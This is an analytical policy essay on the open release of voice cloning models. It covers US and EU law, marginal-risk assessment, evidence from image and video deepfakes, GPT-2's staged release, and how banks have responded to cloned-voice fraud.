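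The Blackburn-Coons bill on deepfakes would do less about telephone scams than its supporters suggest. Senator Marsha Blackburn, one of its sponsors, said in *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026) that AI should not give scammers "a free pass" to exploit someone's voice. But the bill's rule on replicas covers only those made available to the public, so a scam call to one person seems to fall outside it, and the victim would have to rely on the law against fraud.

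NO FAKES is also not yet law. Its sponsors reintroduced it on 20 May 2026, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June. Senator Ted Cruz then blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Neither chamber is known to have passed it since. If Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

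If the bill becomes law, it would block future state laws on digital replicas but preserve existing ones, according to S&P Global (2026). Tennessee's clause on tools would remain, but other states could not copy it.

### The European marking duty

The EU instead requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio to mark the output in a machine-readable form, under Article 50(2) of the AI Act. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), the duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that came onto the market on or after that date. Providers of older systems had until 2 December to comply.

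The extra four months came from a package of amendments that passed by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that providers don't have to mark content that was already in circulation before August, though the European Commission recommends it where feasible. The Commission has also published guidelines and a voluntary code of practice on how to mark content.

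The AI Act exempts many free and open-source systems from its other rules, but not from the marking requirement. So a company that releases an open voice model in Europe as part of its business has to build in some form of marking. A hobbyist who publishes a model non-commercially may fall outside the rule. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. The requirement is too new for anyone to learn much from its enforcement record.

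A marking requirement is easiest to enforce against paid services. A company that builds a cloning website on an open model counts as the provider of that system, so it has to mark the audio even if the model's developer did not. The requirement affects casual users indirectly, because more of the software they download should come with marking switched on. Someone who runs an older copy at home can still produce unmarked audio.

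Professional users who publish a deepfake must also disclose that it is artificial, but this rule doesn't cover purely personal use. A teenager who fakes a classmate's voice probably wouldn't break it, though they might break other laws.

### Would tool liability chill research?

Critics of tool liability fear that developers will stop publishing useful software if they may be held liable for how others use it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected in 2025 that an earlier version of NO FAKES would target tools as well as the fakes people make with them. A hosting site that receives a complaint has good reason to remove even a lawful tool, because keeping it risks a lawsuit and removing it does the site almost no harm.

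Research libraries had a related concern about even earlier drafts. Katherine Klosek of the Association of Research Libraries told Reason that a fixed list of permitted uses offers certainty but is less flexible than fair use, the US doctrine that lets courts excuse some unauthorised copying case by case. She was discussing replicas rather than software, but a list of protected researchers has the same weakness.

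The sponsors have tried to answer these concerns. According to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, the 2026 version exempts libraries, archives and research institutions so that the law doesn't inhibit the study of replicas. The U.S. Senate text is narrower than that summary. It covers nonprofit libraries and archives, accredited nonprofit educational institutions, and their employees, but doesn't mention students, independent programmers or research laboratories outside universities.

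Those groups have produced several of the tools in this history. Jemine was a master's student, Betker built Tortoise at home, and Kyutai is an independent laboratory. The bill probably wouldn't apply to their general tools. People who share models of particular individuals are most at risk, such as a company that clones politicians' voices to test a deepfake detector. An exception for scholarship might protect them, but it covers the use of replicas and doesn't explicitly mention tools.

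Record companies argue that existing law makes enforcement too difficult, and their trade group, the RIAA, gives one reason in its *Summary of Ex Parte Meeting on April 23, 2024* (2024). Section 230, a federal law, protects online services from most lawsuits over what their users post, with an exception for intellectual property. Appeals courts disagree about whether this exception includes rights created by state law. A singer with a strong claim under Tennessee law might therefore be unable to use it against a website in another part of the country, a problem that a federal right would solve.

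There is also a practical case for acting against tools, because takedown notices like Sony's target individual deepfakes, while a single shared voice model can produce any number of new ones. Removing the model could make new deepfakes harder for casual users to produce, though it would not delete existing ones.

The two sides disagree less about general cloning software than their arguments suggest. OpenAI, the RIAA and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA all support the 2026 bill, according to IPWatchdog's *NO FAKES Reintroduced with More Protections for Libraries and Researchers* (2026). A developer of voice models can accept this kind of liability fairly easily because the bill protects general tools. But the two sides do disagree about exceptions. In 2024, the RIAA told the Copyright Office that broad exceptions for speech risk protecting speech too much at the expense of performers.

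Neither side has good evidence about how large the effect on research is. Developers have continued to release open cloning models since Tennessee's law took effect in July 2024, which is slight evidence that it hasn't severely discouraged them. But many of those developers work in China, Japan or France, and they have had little reason to stop because there are no known rulings against a tool's maker under the law. A better test would be to ask American developers whether they had withheld or changed a voice model because of the law, and to check their answers against what they released before and after it took effect.

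## How much risk does open release add?

Some people will misuse any voice cloning tool that anyone can download, and watermarks, licences and laws stop only some of them. But releasing another model adds little harm if those people could have done the same thing with an existing tool. Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing this added danger, called marginal risk.

### The six steps

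The method comes from threat modelling, in which computer security specialists work out who might attack a system and how. For each kind of misuse, an analyst answers six questions:

1. Threat: who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources?
2. Existing risk: how much of this harm happens without open models?
3. Existing defences: which technical measures and laws already limit it?
4. Evidence of marginal risk: what does an open model add, and do the existing defences still work against it?
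5. Ease of defence: how well could new or improved defences deal with the addition?
6. Uncertainty and assumptions: what does the answer take for granted, for example about how fast models will improve?

The added risk can differ widely between types of misuse. Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in the search for software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the models too. They reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images of real people made without consent. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but users could fine-tune an open model on pictures of one person and share the fine-tuned model with people who had no technical skill.

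Kapoor and colleagues also graded one earlier paper on each of seven misuses. Only a paper on child sexual abuse images covered all six steps fully. For voice cloning, they chose *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, by Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019). They found it clear about its assumptions and about the threat of financial scams by people with or without machine learning skills. It covered the other four steps only in part, with "minimal direct comparison" to closed models or other technologies. Because of this gap, the paper can't show on its own that openness adds risk, though Kapoor and colleagues stressed that such gaps don't make a paper wrong.

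Ovadya and Whittlestone explained that a new capability causes lasting harm only if criminals know about it, can use it, and find it worthwhile. Whether they can use it depends partly on how well it fits with what they already do.

### Three misuses compared

The missing comparison is easier to make now that both commercial and open tools have a history.

| Misuse | With no cloning | With a commercial service | With an open model |
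|---|---|---|---|
| Family-emergency call | Cry, claim to be a grandchild and blame a bad line | Copy the relative's voice from a short clip | The same, with no account to trace or close |
| Harassing clone of a private person | Do an impression, edit real recordings or forge messages | Make the voice speak new sentences, unless the company refuses | The same, with nobody to refuse and no company records |
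| Unauthorised song in a star's voice | Find a good impressionist | Choose from the voices on the site | Train a model of any singer and share it |

#### The family-emergency call

A fake emergency call from a relative only has to convince one frightened person for a few minutes, and a poor phone line can hide a poor imitation. Before voice cloning, fraudsters had scripts and ways to collect the money, and in 2019 Ovadya and Whittlestone noted that callers in the United States could easily make a relative's number appear on the victim's phone. Fraudsters can easily add cloning to this scam, but the scam can also work without it.

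For a scammer, the main advantage of an open model over a commercial service is privacy. Most of the companies that Consumer Reports reviewed took the user's word about consent, so a scammer could probably clone a voice with either. But a company can close an account or trace a payment, so a gang that makes thousands of calls might prefer an open model.

The best defences work whichever tool the scammer uses. A grandparent who hangs up and rings the grandchild's usual number is protected from both a cloned voice and a good mimic, and phone companies can make numbers harder to fake. One more open model therefore probably adds little to the risk from this scam.

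This conclusion assumes that a cloned voice doesn't make victims much more likely to pay, which nobody seems to have measured. Researchers could measure it with an "uplift study", which compares what people can do with and without a technology. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes early uplift studies on biological weapons, in which people with a chatbot found relevant information at about the same rate as people with only the internet. For voices, researchers could call volunteers over an ordinary phone line and imitate someone they know, using an actor, a commercial clone and an open clone. If the actor fooled almost as many people as the clones did, cloning would matter little.

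The answer is different for a fraud aimed at one carefully chosen person. An impressionist might not have fooled Fideuram's chairman, who knew the real lawyer personally. A commercial clone could have worked as well as one made with an open tool, though thieves seeking €95 million would have had a strong reason to avoid leaving records with a company.

#### The harassing clone

A teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate usually has recordings of the victim but not much money or skill. Without cloning, the teenager could try an impression, but it is unlikely to convince people who know the victim well and can replay the recording. Cloning therefore adds more to this kind of abuse than to impersonation in a hurried phone call.

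Commercial services offer private people little protection from cloning, since even ElevenLabs' list of blocked voices covers only public figures. But a company can refuse to generate threats or sexual remarks, and it may have records that show which of several suspects made a recording. Victims have neither safeguard when someone runs an open model on a laptop.

How much risk open release adds depends on how well companies use their control over hosted services. A service that accepts any text and identifies customers only by email address is barely safer than a download. Existing defences, such as harassment laws and removal by social media sites, mostly help after other people have heard the recording.

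Harassment is the misuse with the least evidence. Few cases are on record, and no known study compares the tools harassers use. Open release could add a serious risk for private victims even if little of the harm appears in the public record.

#### The song in a star's voice

Impressionists have always been able to imitate famous singers, but few people are good at it and each performance takes work. A trained voice model can convert any number of songs, and its maker can give it to thousands of people. Free training code made this possible on a large scale in 2023, when fans could make models of whichever singers they liked and exchange them on AI Hub.

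Ovadya and Whittlestone distinguish a "data hazard", such as code that helps people with some technical skill, from a "product hazard", which is software that anyone can use directly. The original so-vits-svc was closer to a data hazard, but within days 34j's easier version came closer to a product hazard.

Commercial services made song imitations even easier, but record companies could pressure them. Voicify, for example, whose underlying software isn't known, withdrew several famous singers' voices after a legal threat. Nobody could withdraw the models that fans had trained and saved at home, so openness made a larger difference to song imitations than to the phone scam.

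The defences, such as Sony's takedown notices, are weak but not useless. The size of the harm is uncertain, because a song that takes income from a singer does more harm than a joke that everyone recognises as fake.

Free training code probably added a lot to this misuse in early 2023. By the same reasoning, a similar converter released today would add almost nothing, because RVC is already available.

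### The shifting baseline

RVC illustrates a criticism of judging releases by their marginal risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) describes two baselines. A pre-AI baseline compares a new model with a world without modern AI, and a post-AI baseline compares it with the riskiest models already available. With a post-AI baseline, every release can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

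Kyutai used a post-AI baseline in September 2025, when it justified releasing its small cloning model by comparing it with existing ones. The next developer could make the same argument and count Kyutai's model among the existing ones.

Small increases in harm can compound quickly. If each of ten releases raised the harm from cloned voices by 5% over the level before it, the total would rise by 63%. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this kind of exponential growth and rejects judging an open release only by comparison with the previous one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that the total could rise without anyone detecting it. That is a real danger with voice cloning, because nobody measures the total harm well.

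The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* puts the objection more bluntly, arguing that a developer can pass the test by taking smaller steps, and that if ten companies each add 1% to the risk in a month, the total rises by 10%. A reader replied that risks from different developers overlap, and the author accepted the correction. The exchange was about catastrophes caused by AI, but losses from fraud can overlap too. Two cloning tools don't cause twice the losses of one if the same criminals use them to defraud the same people.

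Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six large AI companies had safety policies that considered competitors' models in this way. They point out that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers. They add that the total risk stays the same only if it does not grow with the number of users and the models are not more dangerous in combination.

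Neither condition is safe to assume for voice cloning. An easier tool can attract people who would never have installed the earlier ones. People can also use an open model to fake the consent recordings that some commercial services require, which makes those services easier to misuse. An analyst who treats the services as a fixed alternative would miss this effect.

### Can the framework survive the objection?

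Judging the risk of a release still requires some baseline. If tools were judged only on whether they could imitate someone without consent, every cloning tool would fail, including those that restore patients' voices. Banning one more model would take it away from honest users, while fraudsters could keep using the others.

For harms that existed before AI, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends measuring marginal risk, which is the increase over a baseline, if developers define that baseline clearly. Otherwise, each company may behave recklessly because it expects its competitors to do so. Developers should also measure the increase in absolute numbers, because a slight increase in a common phone scam could hurt more people than a doubling of a rare one.

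The best way to deal with the shifting baseline is to limit total risk as well as added risk. According to the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, companies or regulators should decide how much risk is tolerable and keep that threshold stable. Better defences can then keep the added risk low even as models improve. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state their baseline and prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

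Kapoor and colleagues' framework allows for this. It can be used to compare a release with several baselines, including hypothetical ones, and they didn't present it as a complete rule for deciding whether to release a model. It can't be used to weigh the added risk against the benefits, account for the downsides of keeping a model closed, or assess dangers nobody has thought of.

Nobody has set such a limit for voice cloning. Tse, Galeev and colleagues wrote in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) that even for AI in general, there were no risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. They argue that developers should set stricter limits for such models because developers lose most of their control over them after release. But their framework covers only the most capable general-purpose models, not a small program that copies voices on a laptop.

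Voice developers could start by comparing every release with both the best available tools and the tools of a fixed year, such as 2019, and publishing the results. The fixed comparison would show how far cloning had advanced since the first open copy of Google's system. Better crime figures would still be needed to measure harm, because the comparison would only measure what the tools can do.

The objection is more convincing against the whole field than against the latest developer. If nine good cloning tools are already public, withholding a tenth can't undo the harm they made possible. The developers of all ten could have prevented more harm by agreeing on a limit earlier, but a developer who assesses only its own release has no reason to consider that.

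### What the history of image models adds

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) argues, based on the history of image and video generators, that misuse depends a good deal on how each model is made and released. If that is right, one developer's caution can still make a difference once similar tools are public.

OpenAI launched its image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022 as a hosted service that blocked sexual content and celebrities' names. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that people used it on a large scale to make sexual images of particular individuals. Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion that August. It had trained the model on web data that included pornography, and users could switch off the safety filter. In September, a technique called DreamBooth made it possible to teach such a model someone's appearance from three to five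 photographs.

The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received 4,700 reports of child sexual exploitation involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. The reports cover more than images, including guides to grooming, and more reporting may explain part of the increase. But the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* cites several studies linking a significant increase in sexual images of adults and children to open image models. The evidence for marginal risk is much better for images than for voices.

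#### A filtered model between two unfiltered ones

The most interesting evidence comes from three generations of Stable Diffusion. Stability AI filtered adult content out of the training data for version 2, released in November 2022. After users complained, it apparently stopped filtering for its next model, SDXL, released in July 2023. Kamachee and colleagues counted sexual images and models on Civitai, a model-sharing site.

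| Generation | Adult content filtered from training data? | Search results for sexual images | Models tagged as sexual | Sexual models per 100 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | No | More than 179,000 | 37,075 | 49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Yes | 128 | 186 | 20 |
| SDXL | Apparently not | More than 300,000 | 19,015 | 69 |

Version 2, which was filtered, had about 200 times fewer sexual models than version 1, but much of that fall reflects version 2's general unpopularity. The last column implies that users made roughly 76,000 other models from version 1 and only about 900 from version 2. The filter may have contributed to this unpopularity, since some users complained about the missing sexual content, but they also disliked how badly version 2 imitated celebrities and artists.

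The comparison also doesn't show that abuse fell overall, because people who wanted sexual images could still use version 1. Stability AI's choice clearly affected which of its models people used for sexual content, but a search count can't show how many people it protected from abuse.

#### The evidence on video

Kamachee and colleagues compared ten popular families of open video models. They searched three general and three sexual forums on Reddit, Civitai, and an archive of Civitai's models. Alibaba's Wan 2.x accounted for 40% of the search results on the sexual forums and 16% on the general ones. Stable Video Diffusion accounted for 46% and 24%, respectively. Some other results were inconsistent. For example, LTX-Video was overrepresented among sexual models on Civitai but hardly appeared on the sexual forums.

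This evidence has two important weaknesses. First, the researchers counted sexual content in general, because searching for abusive material would have been unethical and possibly illegal. They had to assume that a model popular for sexual content was also popular for abusive material. Second, the developers disclosed very little about their safeguards, so the researchers could not directly link particular safeguards to levels of misuse. Alibaba, for instance, reported that it had filtered Wan's training data, but gave no details that would explain why people still used the model for sexual videos.

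Closed models can also be misused on a large scale. In January 2026, people used Grok, xAI's hosted tool, to make as many as 7,751 sexualised images in an hour. Keeping the weights private didn't prevent this, though xAI could change the tool after the abuse began, which the developer of an open model can't do.

#### How much carries over to voices?

Filtering training data is much less useful for voice models than for image models. An image generator can draw landscapes and clothed people without training on pornography. A cloning tool has to learn how human voices differ, and honest users need that ability as much as impostors do. Leaving out famous speakers wouldn't prevent their voices from being cloned, because zero-shot models such as VALL-E can copy voices that were not in their training data. A developer could exclude sexual recordings, which might make some abusive clones less realistic,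 but the model could still read out sexual text.

An open voice model adds less to what people can already do than Stable Diffusion did, at least until commercial voice services become stricter. When Stable Diffusion appeared, DALL-E 2 had safeguards against sexual images, so open release gave people something that a leading commercial service didn't allow. Many commercial voice services, by contrast, would clone a stranger's voice for anyone who ticked a box.

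Kamachee and colleagues' argument about inconvenience applies better to voice cloning. They say safeguards can still help after a dangerous model is public, and draw a comparison with online piracy. One study they cite found that removing links to pirated material from search results increased legal sales by 11% to 14%, even though determined users could still find it. Many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers without much skill, so even a small obstacle may stop some of them.

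The same could be true of a teenager who wants to clone a classmate, but probably not of a fraud gang. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly describes removal from sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face as a significant barrier to many casual misusers, but says motivated people will likely find copies elsewhere.

Singing models are the closest match to the image case, because in both, hobbyists fine-tuned open models on particular people and shared the results with others who couldn't have made them. Researchers could repeat the Civitai count by recording which converter each shared model of a famous singer requires. They could also track new uploads of fake songs before and after a major site removed such models, to see whether the removal reduced imitations or only moved them elsewhere.

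## What would staged release have changed?

No developer is known to have released a voice cloning model in planned stages, so the effect can only be estimated. The nearest precedent is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in four stages during 2019.

### How OpenAI staged GPT-2

GPT-2 continues text that a user has started, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to write fake news. OpenAI had trained four versions with different numbers of parameters, or weights. It released the smallest first and waited about three months before each larger one. The intervals gave it time to analyse risks and benefits as model size increased, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019).

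| Version | Released | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | February 2019 | None given |
| 355 million | May 2019 | 6.07 |
| 774 million | 20 August 2019 | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | 5 November 2019 | 6.91 |

The August date comes from Wikipedia's *GPT-2* article and the November date from Synced (2019). Researchers at Cornell University surveyed readers to get the credibility scores.

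With the second version, OpenAI also published a simple detector and a collection of texts written by larger models, so researchers could study the output of models they couldn't yet run. By August, four universities and institutes were analysing the full-size model under private agreements. Cornell studied how easily people believed its text, the Middlebury Institute looked at how extremists might use it, the University of Oregon examined its biases, and the University of Texas studied how well detectors recognised its text after the model was fine-tuned.

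The studies produced some useful results. In one group of readers, 72% found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, though a person had picked the better GPT-2 samples. The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the largest model's texts, but OpenAI thought a detector in everyday use might need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

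At least one of these findings influenced OpenAI's decision. The company became more willing to release the largest model because its text was only slightly more credible than that of the version already public. OpenAI had also looked for misuse and found people discussing spam and phishing, but "no strong evidence" that anyone had tried either. It conceded that it couldn't be aware of every threat.

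### The copy that came before the last stage

By 20 August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had published a full-size version. Following OpenAI's example, the software company Hugging Face decided against releasing the large model, and the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the large versions of their own text generator, Grover. OpenAI concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible".

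Before the end of the month, two master's students at Brown University had released a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues wrote in *OpenGPT-2* that the two had no experience with language models. The students adapted Grover's code and used about $50,000 worth of computing power, which Google provided. They argued that an "overwhelming number" of people could do the same, and that defenders needed large models to recognise machine-written text. They had also tried several times to ask GPT-2's developers about details, without success.

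So the restraint of more than five groups kept a similar model from the public only until two students outside those groups released one. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, partly to give other developers an example of a complete staged release. For at least the last two months of that schedule, it was withholding a model when the public could already get a similar one.

GPT-2's staged release is weak evidence that staging prevents harm. OpenAI found almost no misuse, which could mean that the delay worked or that few people wanted to misuse the model. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, answered that the field needed historical examples of how to handle risky research, and that somebody had to create them.

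Copying a model also gets cheaper over time. According to Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, by June 2024 anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20. A delay that depends on the cost of copying would be much shorter for the same model today.

### A menu of release options

While OpenAI was between release stages, Ovadya and Whittlestone proposed a wider range of release options for synthetic media (generated or altered audio, video, images and text). They wanted developers to make three separate decisions about release instead of a single yes-or-no decision.

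| Decision | Options they listed |
|---|---|
| What to release | The idea, a paper, code, training data, a trained model or a program ready to run, each in weaker or stronger forms |
| When | At once, on a set date, after regular reviews, after an outside event, or in stages of increasing power |
| To whom | Everyone, approved applicants, people with an audited safety level, or trusted groups of researchers |

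An "outside event" could be somebody else's release of the same technology. Under that rule, Microsoft would have kept VALL-E private until the open version of VALL-E X appeared in August 2023, and could then have released it.

For systems that can imitate people, Ovadya and Whittlestone added four safeguards: asking for the imitated person's consent, not trying to defeat detectors, watermarking the output, and keeping a central record of everything the system generates. They described these as imperfect layers of defence. Lyrebird, a voice cloning company, was already requiring users to speak particular phrases in 2019. The central record is hard to combine with open release because developers can't monitor how people use open models.

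The main reason to act early was what they called an "access ratchet". Once a tool is easy to use and criminals know it pays, there is generally no way to undo the access. A delay slows this process and may give society time to build defences. Writing separately in MIT Technology Review, Ovadya warned that such efforts may often "buy us only a little more time", which platforms and policymakers would have to use well.

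Ovadya and Whittlestone also described several ways restriction can fail. Two harmless pieces of research may be dangerous in combination. Progress may come in steps so small that nobody can say which one made the research dangerous. A "defector" may gain an advantage by ignoring an agreement that everyone else keeps.

### What the stages of a voice model would look like

Releasing GPT-2 in stages by model size worked reasonably well because larger versions wrote more convincing text. Size is less suitable for staging voice models, since a small one may clone a voice well enough to deceive someone on the telephone. A developer could instead stage access to cloning, for example by publishing preset voices first, then offering cloning on its own servers to vetted users, and releasing the encoder last.

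Kyutai came close to staged release by accident when it released a model without an encoder and later released two that could clone voices. But it announced no plan to stage the releases, and there is no known study of misuse between them. OpenAI widened access to voice cloning from a few partners to approved customers, but never published the weights.

VibeVoice is the clearest case in which staged release might have changed a developer's decision. Microsoft released the model's two sizes a day apart. If it had waited three months between them, as OpenAI did, it might have learned of the misuse while the better cloning model was still private. It could then have cancelled the second release instead of trying to reverse it.

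Releasing the smaller model first would have revealed the misuse only if people had misused that model in the same way. Microsoft never said which of the two models they had used, and they may have used only the larger one. The public would also have lost little cloning ability, since an older Alibaba model copied voices almost as well.

### What is a delay worth?

To estimate the value of staged release, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened if a tool had appeared later. A delay can help in two ways. It postpones the harm that depended on the delayed tool, and it reduces later harm if it brings some defence forward. As a formula:

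- Harm postponed = *L* × *d* × *s*
- Harm prevented = *L* × *r* × *a*

*L* is the yearly loss from cloned voices, *d* is the delay in years, and *s* is the share of cases that could not have happened without the tool. *r* is the fraction by which a defence cuts losses, and *a* is how many years sooner it arrives than it otherwise would.

In an illustrative case, yearly losses are $5 million, release is delayed by six months, and 30% of cases depend on the tool. The delay postpones 5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = $0.75 million of losses. If the delay also means that a defence which cuts losses by 10% arrives five years earlier, that saves 5 × 0.1 × 5 = $2.5 million. The $5 million is similar to the FBI's estimate of yearly losses to distress scams. The other inputs are invented.

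| Change to the example | Postponed | Prevented |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.75 million | $2.5 million |
| The defence arrives six months earlier, not five years | $0.75 million | $0.25 million |
| No defence arrives earlier | $0.75 million | Nothing |
| Only 5% of cases depend on the tool | $0.125 million | $2.5 million |
| The delay lasts two years | $3 million | $2.5 million |
| Yearly losses are $100 million | $15 million | $50 million |

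A six-month delay can bring a defence forward by five years, but only if it prompts somebody to do something they would otherwise have put off until after a disaster. Suppose a bank would have dropped voice passwords in 2026, after a theft, but does so in 2021 because a developer warned it. The bank gains five years, however short the delay was. If the bank ignores the warning and keeps to its old timetable, *a* is zero. In the example, the defence has to arrive at least 18 months early to be worth more than the postponement.

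Delaying a tool's release can prevent harm or only postpone it. If fraudsters would have used the tool for three years whenever it came out, a delay only shifts those three years. But if something better would have replaced it in 2027 anyway, a later release leaves less time for misuse and so prevents some of the harm.

The delay could even make *a* negative. A critic quoted in Wikipedia's article on GPT-2 argued that society had survived Photoshop "precisely because everyone knows about Photoshop". By that reasoning, public familiarity with voice cloning is a defence, since grandparents who have heard a cloned voice may be harder to fool with one. Holding a tool back delays that familiarity.

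Recorded losses are best treated as a minimum, since much misuse goes unreported or unnoticed. Raising *L* increases both results by the same proportion and doesn't change which is larger, so better crime figures alone would not show whether a delay is useful mainly for postponing harm or for preparing defences.

### Three versions of the past

The history of voice cloning tools gives some idea of what *d* could have been. The delays in this table are rough estimates based on how soon copies appeared.

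| Who stages the release | Who would have defected | Likely delay | Defences that could have used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | Students, hobbyists, rival companies | Up to about a year until 2023; little or none by 2025 | Detectors, if the developer shared samples |
| The leading developers together | Start-ups, hobbyists, companies outside the agreement | Perhaps one to two years | Detectors, and banks if they believed the release date |
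| Everyone, under rules that law and hosting sites enforce | Anonymous uploaders, foreign hosts, archive sites | Perhaps a year or more for casual users; much less for fraud gangs | Detectors, banks' voice passwords and call-back rules, if the law also required banks to act |

#### One developer alone

Staged release would have had the best chance of delaying public access to voice cloning in 2019, when Jemine, a lone developer, released the first open copy of Google's system. Jemine could have released it with preset voices and added the encoder needed to clone new voices later. Nobody else is known to have published a working copy at the time, so the public might have waited many more months for a cloning tool. But little misuse was on record in 2019, so the delay would have postponed little harm.

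By 2023 voice cloning caused more harm, but any one developer had less control over it. Microsoft withheld VALL-E altogether, which is stricter than staged release, but an open equivalent still appeared after about seven months. If we assume, for illustration, that harm is $5 million a year and 30% of cases depend on an open equivalent, a seven-month delay would postpone about $0.9 million of harm. But ElevenLabs opened its cloning service to the public in the same month that Microsoft announced VALL-E. If that service left only 5% of cases dependent on an open equivalent, the delay would postpone only about $0.15 million.

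A developer that staged its release alone in 2025 would have gained almost nothing, because people could download several other cloning models. At most, it could have delayed public access to the best one.

A seven-month delay would have been long enough to train a detector if Microsoft had given researchers recordings made with VALL-E, as OpenAI did with texts from GPT-2. It would probably have been too short for a large bank to replace its voice passwords, even if the bank had begun at once. Companies would hardly have needed a delay to adopt a call-back rule, under which an employee rings a known number before sending money, because it requires no new technology.

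#### The leading developers together

Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI all withheld the cloning models described earlier, so they already acted almost as if they had coordinated. But they published papers that outsiders could copy, and a formal agreement would have had to cover those too. Most of VoCo's 31-month lag passed before Google published the design that Jemine used. A delay of one to two years therefore seems possible, but only if the companies had also published less of their research.

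A voluntary agreement was reached, but it came late and had too few members to control supply. Partnership on AI (2024), a non-profit that brings companies and civil society together, says it drew on more than 100 institutions to write its recommendations on synthetic media. It launched them in February 2023 with ten organisations from industry, media and civil society. RVC appeared the following month, and its developers didn't need anyone's agreement to release it.

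An agreement with ten signatories might have been enough in 2018, when few teams could build a good cloning system. By 2026 it would have needed Alibaba, Mistral, Kyutai and many smaller teams, each of which could have won users by leaving. Such restraint was fragile even with GPT-2, when the copy cost $50,000 and more than five capable groups held back.

Coordination between developers could have helped banks more than a lone developer's caution did. By the time OpenAI warned banks in March 2024, criminals already had other tools. A shared release date, announced while good cloning was still rare, would have given banks a real deadline. Ovadya and Whittlestone pointed to a similar practice in computer security, where researchers who find a flaw often keep it secret until the software's maker has had time to fix it. But a software maker can send one repair to all its customers, while no single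 organisation can protect every family, and every bank that identifies customers by voice, from voice cloning.

#### Law and hosting sites

A law could have required developers to offer cloning as a hosted service for some months before publishing the weights, and barred sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face from hosting the weights during that time. Kamachee and colleagues describe developers and hosting sites as bottlenecks in the supply of video models, because a small number of each serve a very large number of users. Voice models reach the public in much the same way.

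The people most likely to defect would have been those a court can't easily find. After the owners of so-vits-svc and VibeVoice deleted them, other people's copies kept them available. Kamachee and colleagues also found a website that archives models and content from Civitai to evade moderation. Enforcement would therefore have delayed casual users much more than fraud gangs.

The timing would have been the hardest part. Tennessee's law took effect in 2024 and the European marking duty in 2026, long after the first open tools appeared. To stage the release of Jemine's tool, lawmakers would have had to pass a law by early 2019, based on a forecast. Somebody can be right about a danger and still misjudge when it will arrive. Clark later wrote about this difficulty when he looked back on GPT-2 in the essay that Willison describes, recalling a traders' saying that the market can stay irrational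 longer than you can stay solvent.

A law could also have strengthened defences directly by requiring banks to stop accepting a voice as proof of identity by a certain date, without restricting any developer. This requirement would have helped against both commercial and open tools, which none of the three versions of staging would have done. Jakimenko (2026), in *New anti-deepfake rules ignore a key risk AI creates for banks*, objects that the EU's AI Act has a "gaping hole" where rules on identity verification should be.

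### Did defenders act on warnings?

A delay reduces later harm only if somebody uses the time, so much depends on how banks respond. They had reasons to like voice passwords. HSBC UK (2021) credited its Voice ID system, used by more than 2.8 million customers, with stopping almost £249 million of attempted telephone fraud in a year. The main alternative was security questions, whose answers criminals can steal or guess, so a bank that dropped voice checks too early could have made fraud easier.

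In February 2023, the journalist Joseph Cox used a clone of his own voice to get into his Lloyds Bank account, according to Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account*. He made the clone by uploading five minutes of his speech to a free ElevenLabs service. His test gave banks a clear warning and a chance to act before the method became common among criminals.

In May 2024, two months after OpenAI urged banks to phase out voice authentication, the Bank of Ireland announced plans to introduce it (Biometric Update, *Bank of Ireland to introduce voice biometrics to authentication for phone interactions*). Synthetic-voice attacks on financial institutions rose about twentyfold that year, according to ABA Banking Journal (2026), although better detection may account for part of the rise.

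In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference that it terrified him that some institutions still accepted a voiceprint, the stored description of a customer's voice, as proof of identity (PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Says AI Has ‘Defeated’ Bank Voice ID Protections*). American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* found banks reconsidering how much to rely on voices and faces. PYMNTS's *Banks Rethink Identity Checks as AI Fakes Voices and Faces* (2026) suggests they were still doing so more than a year later.

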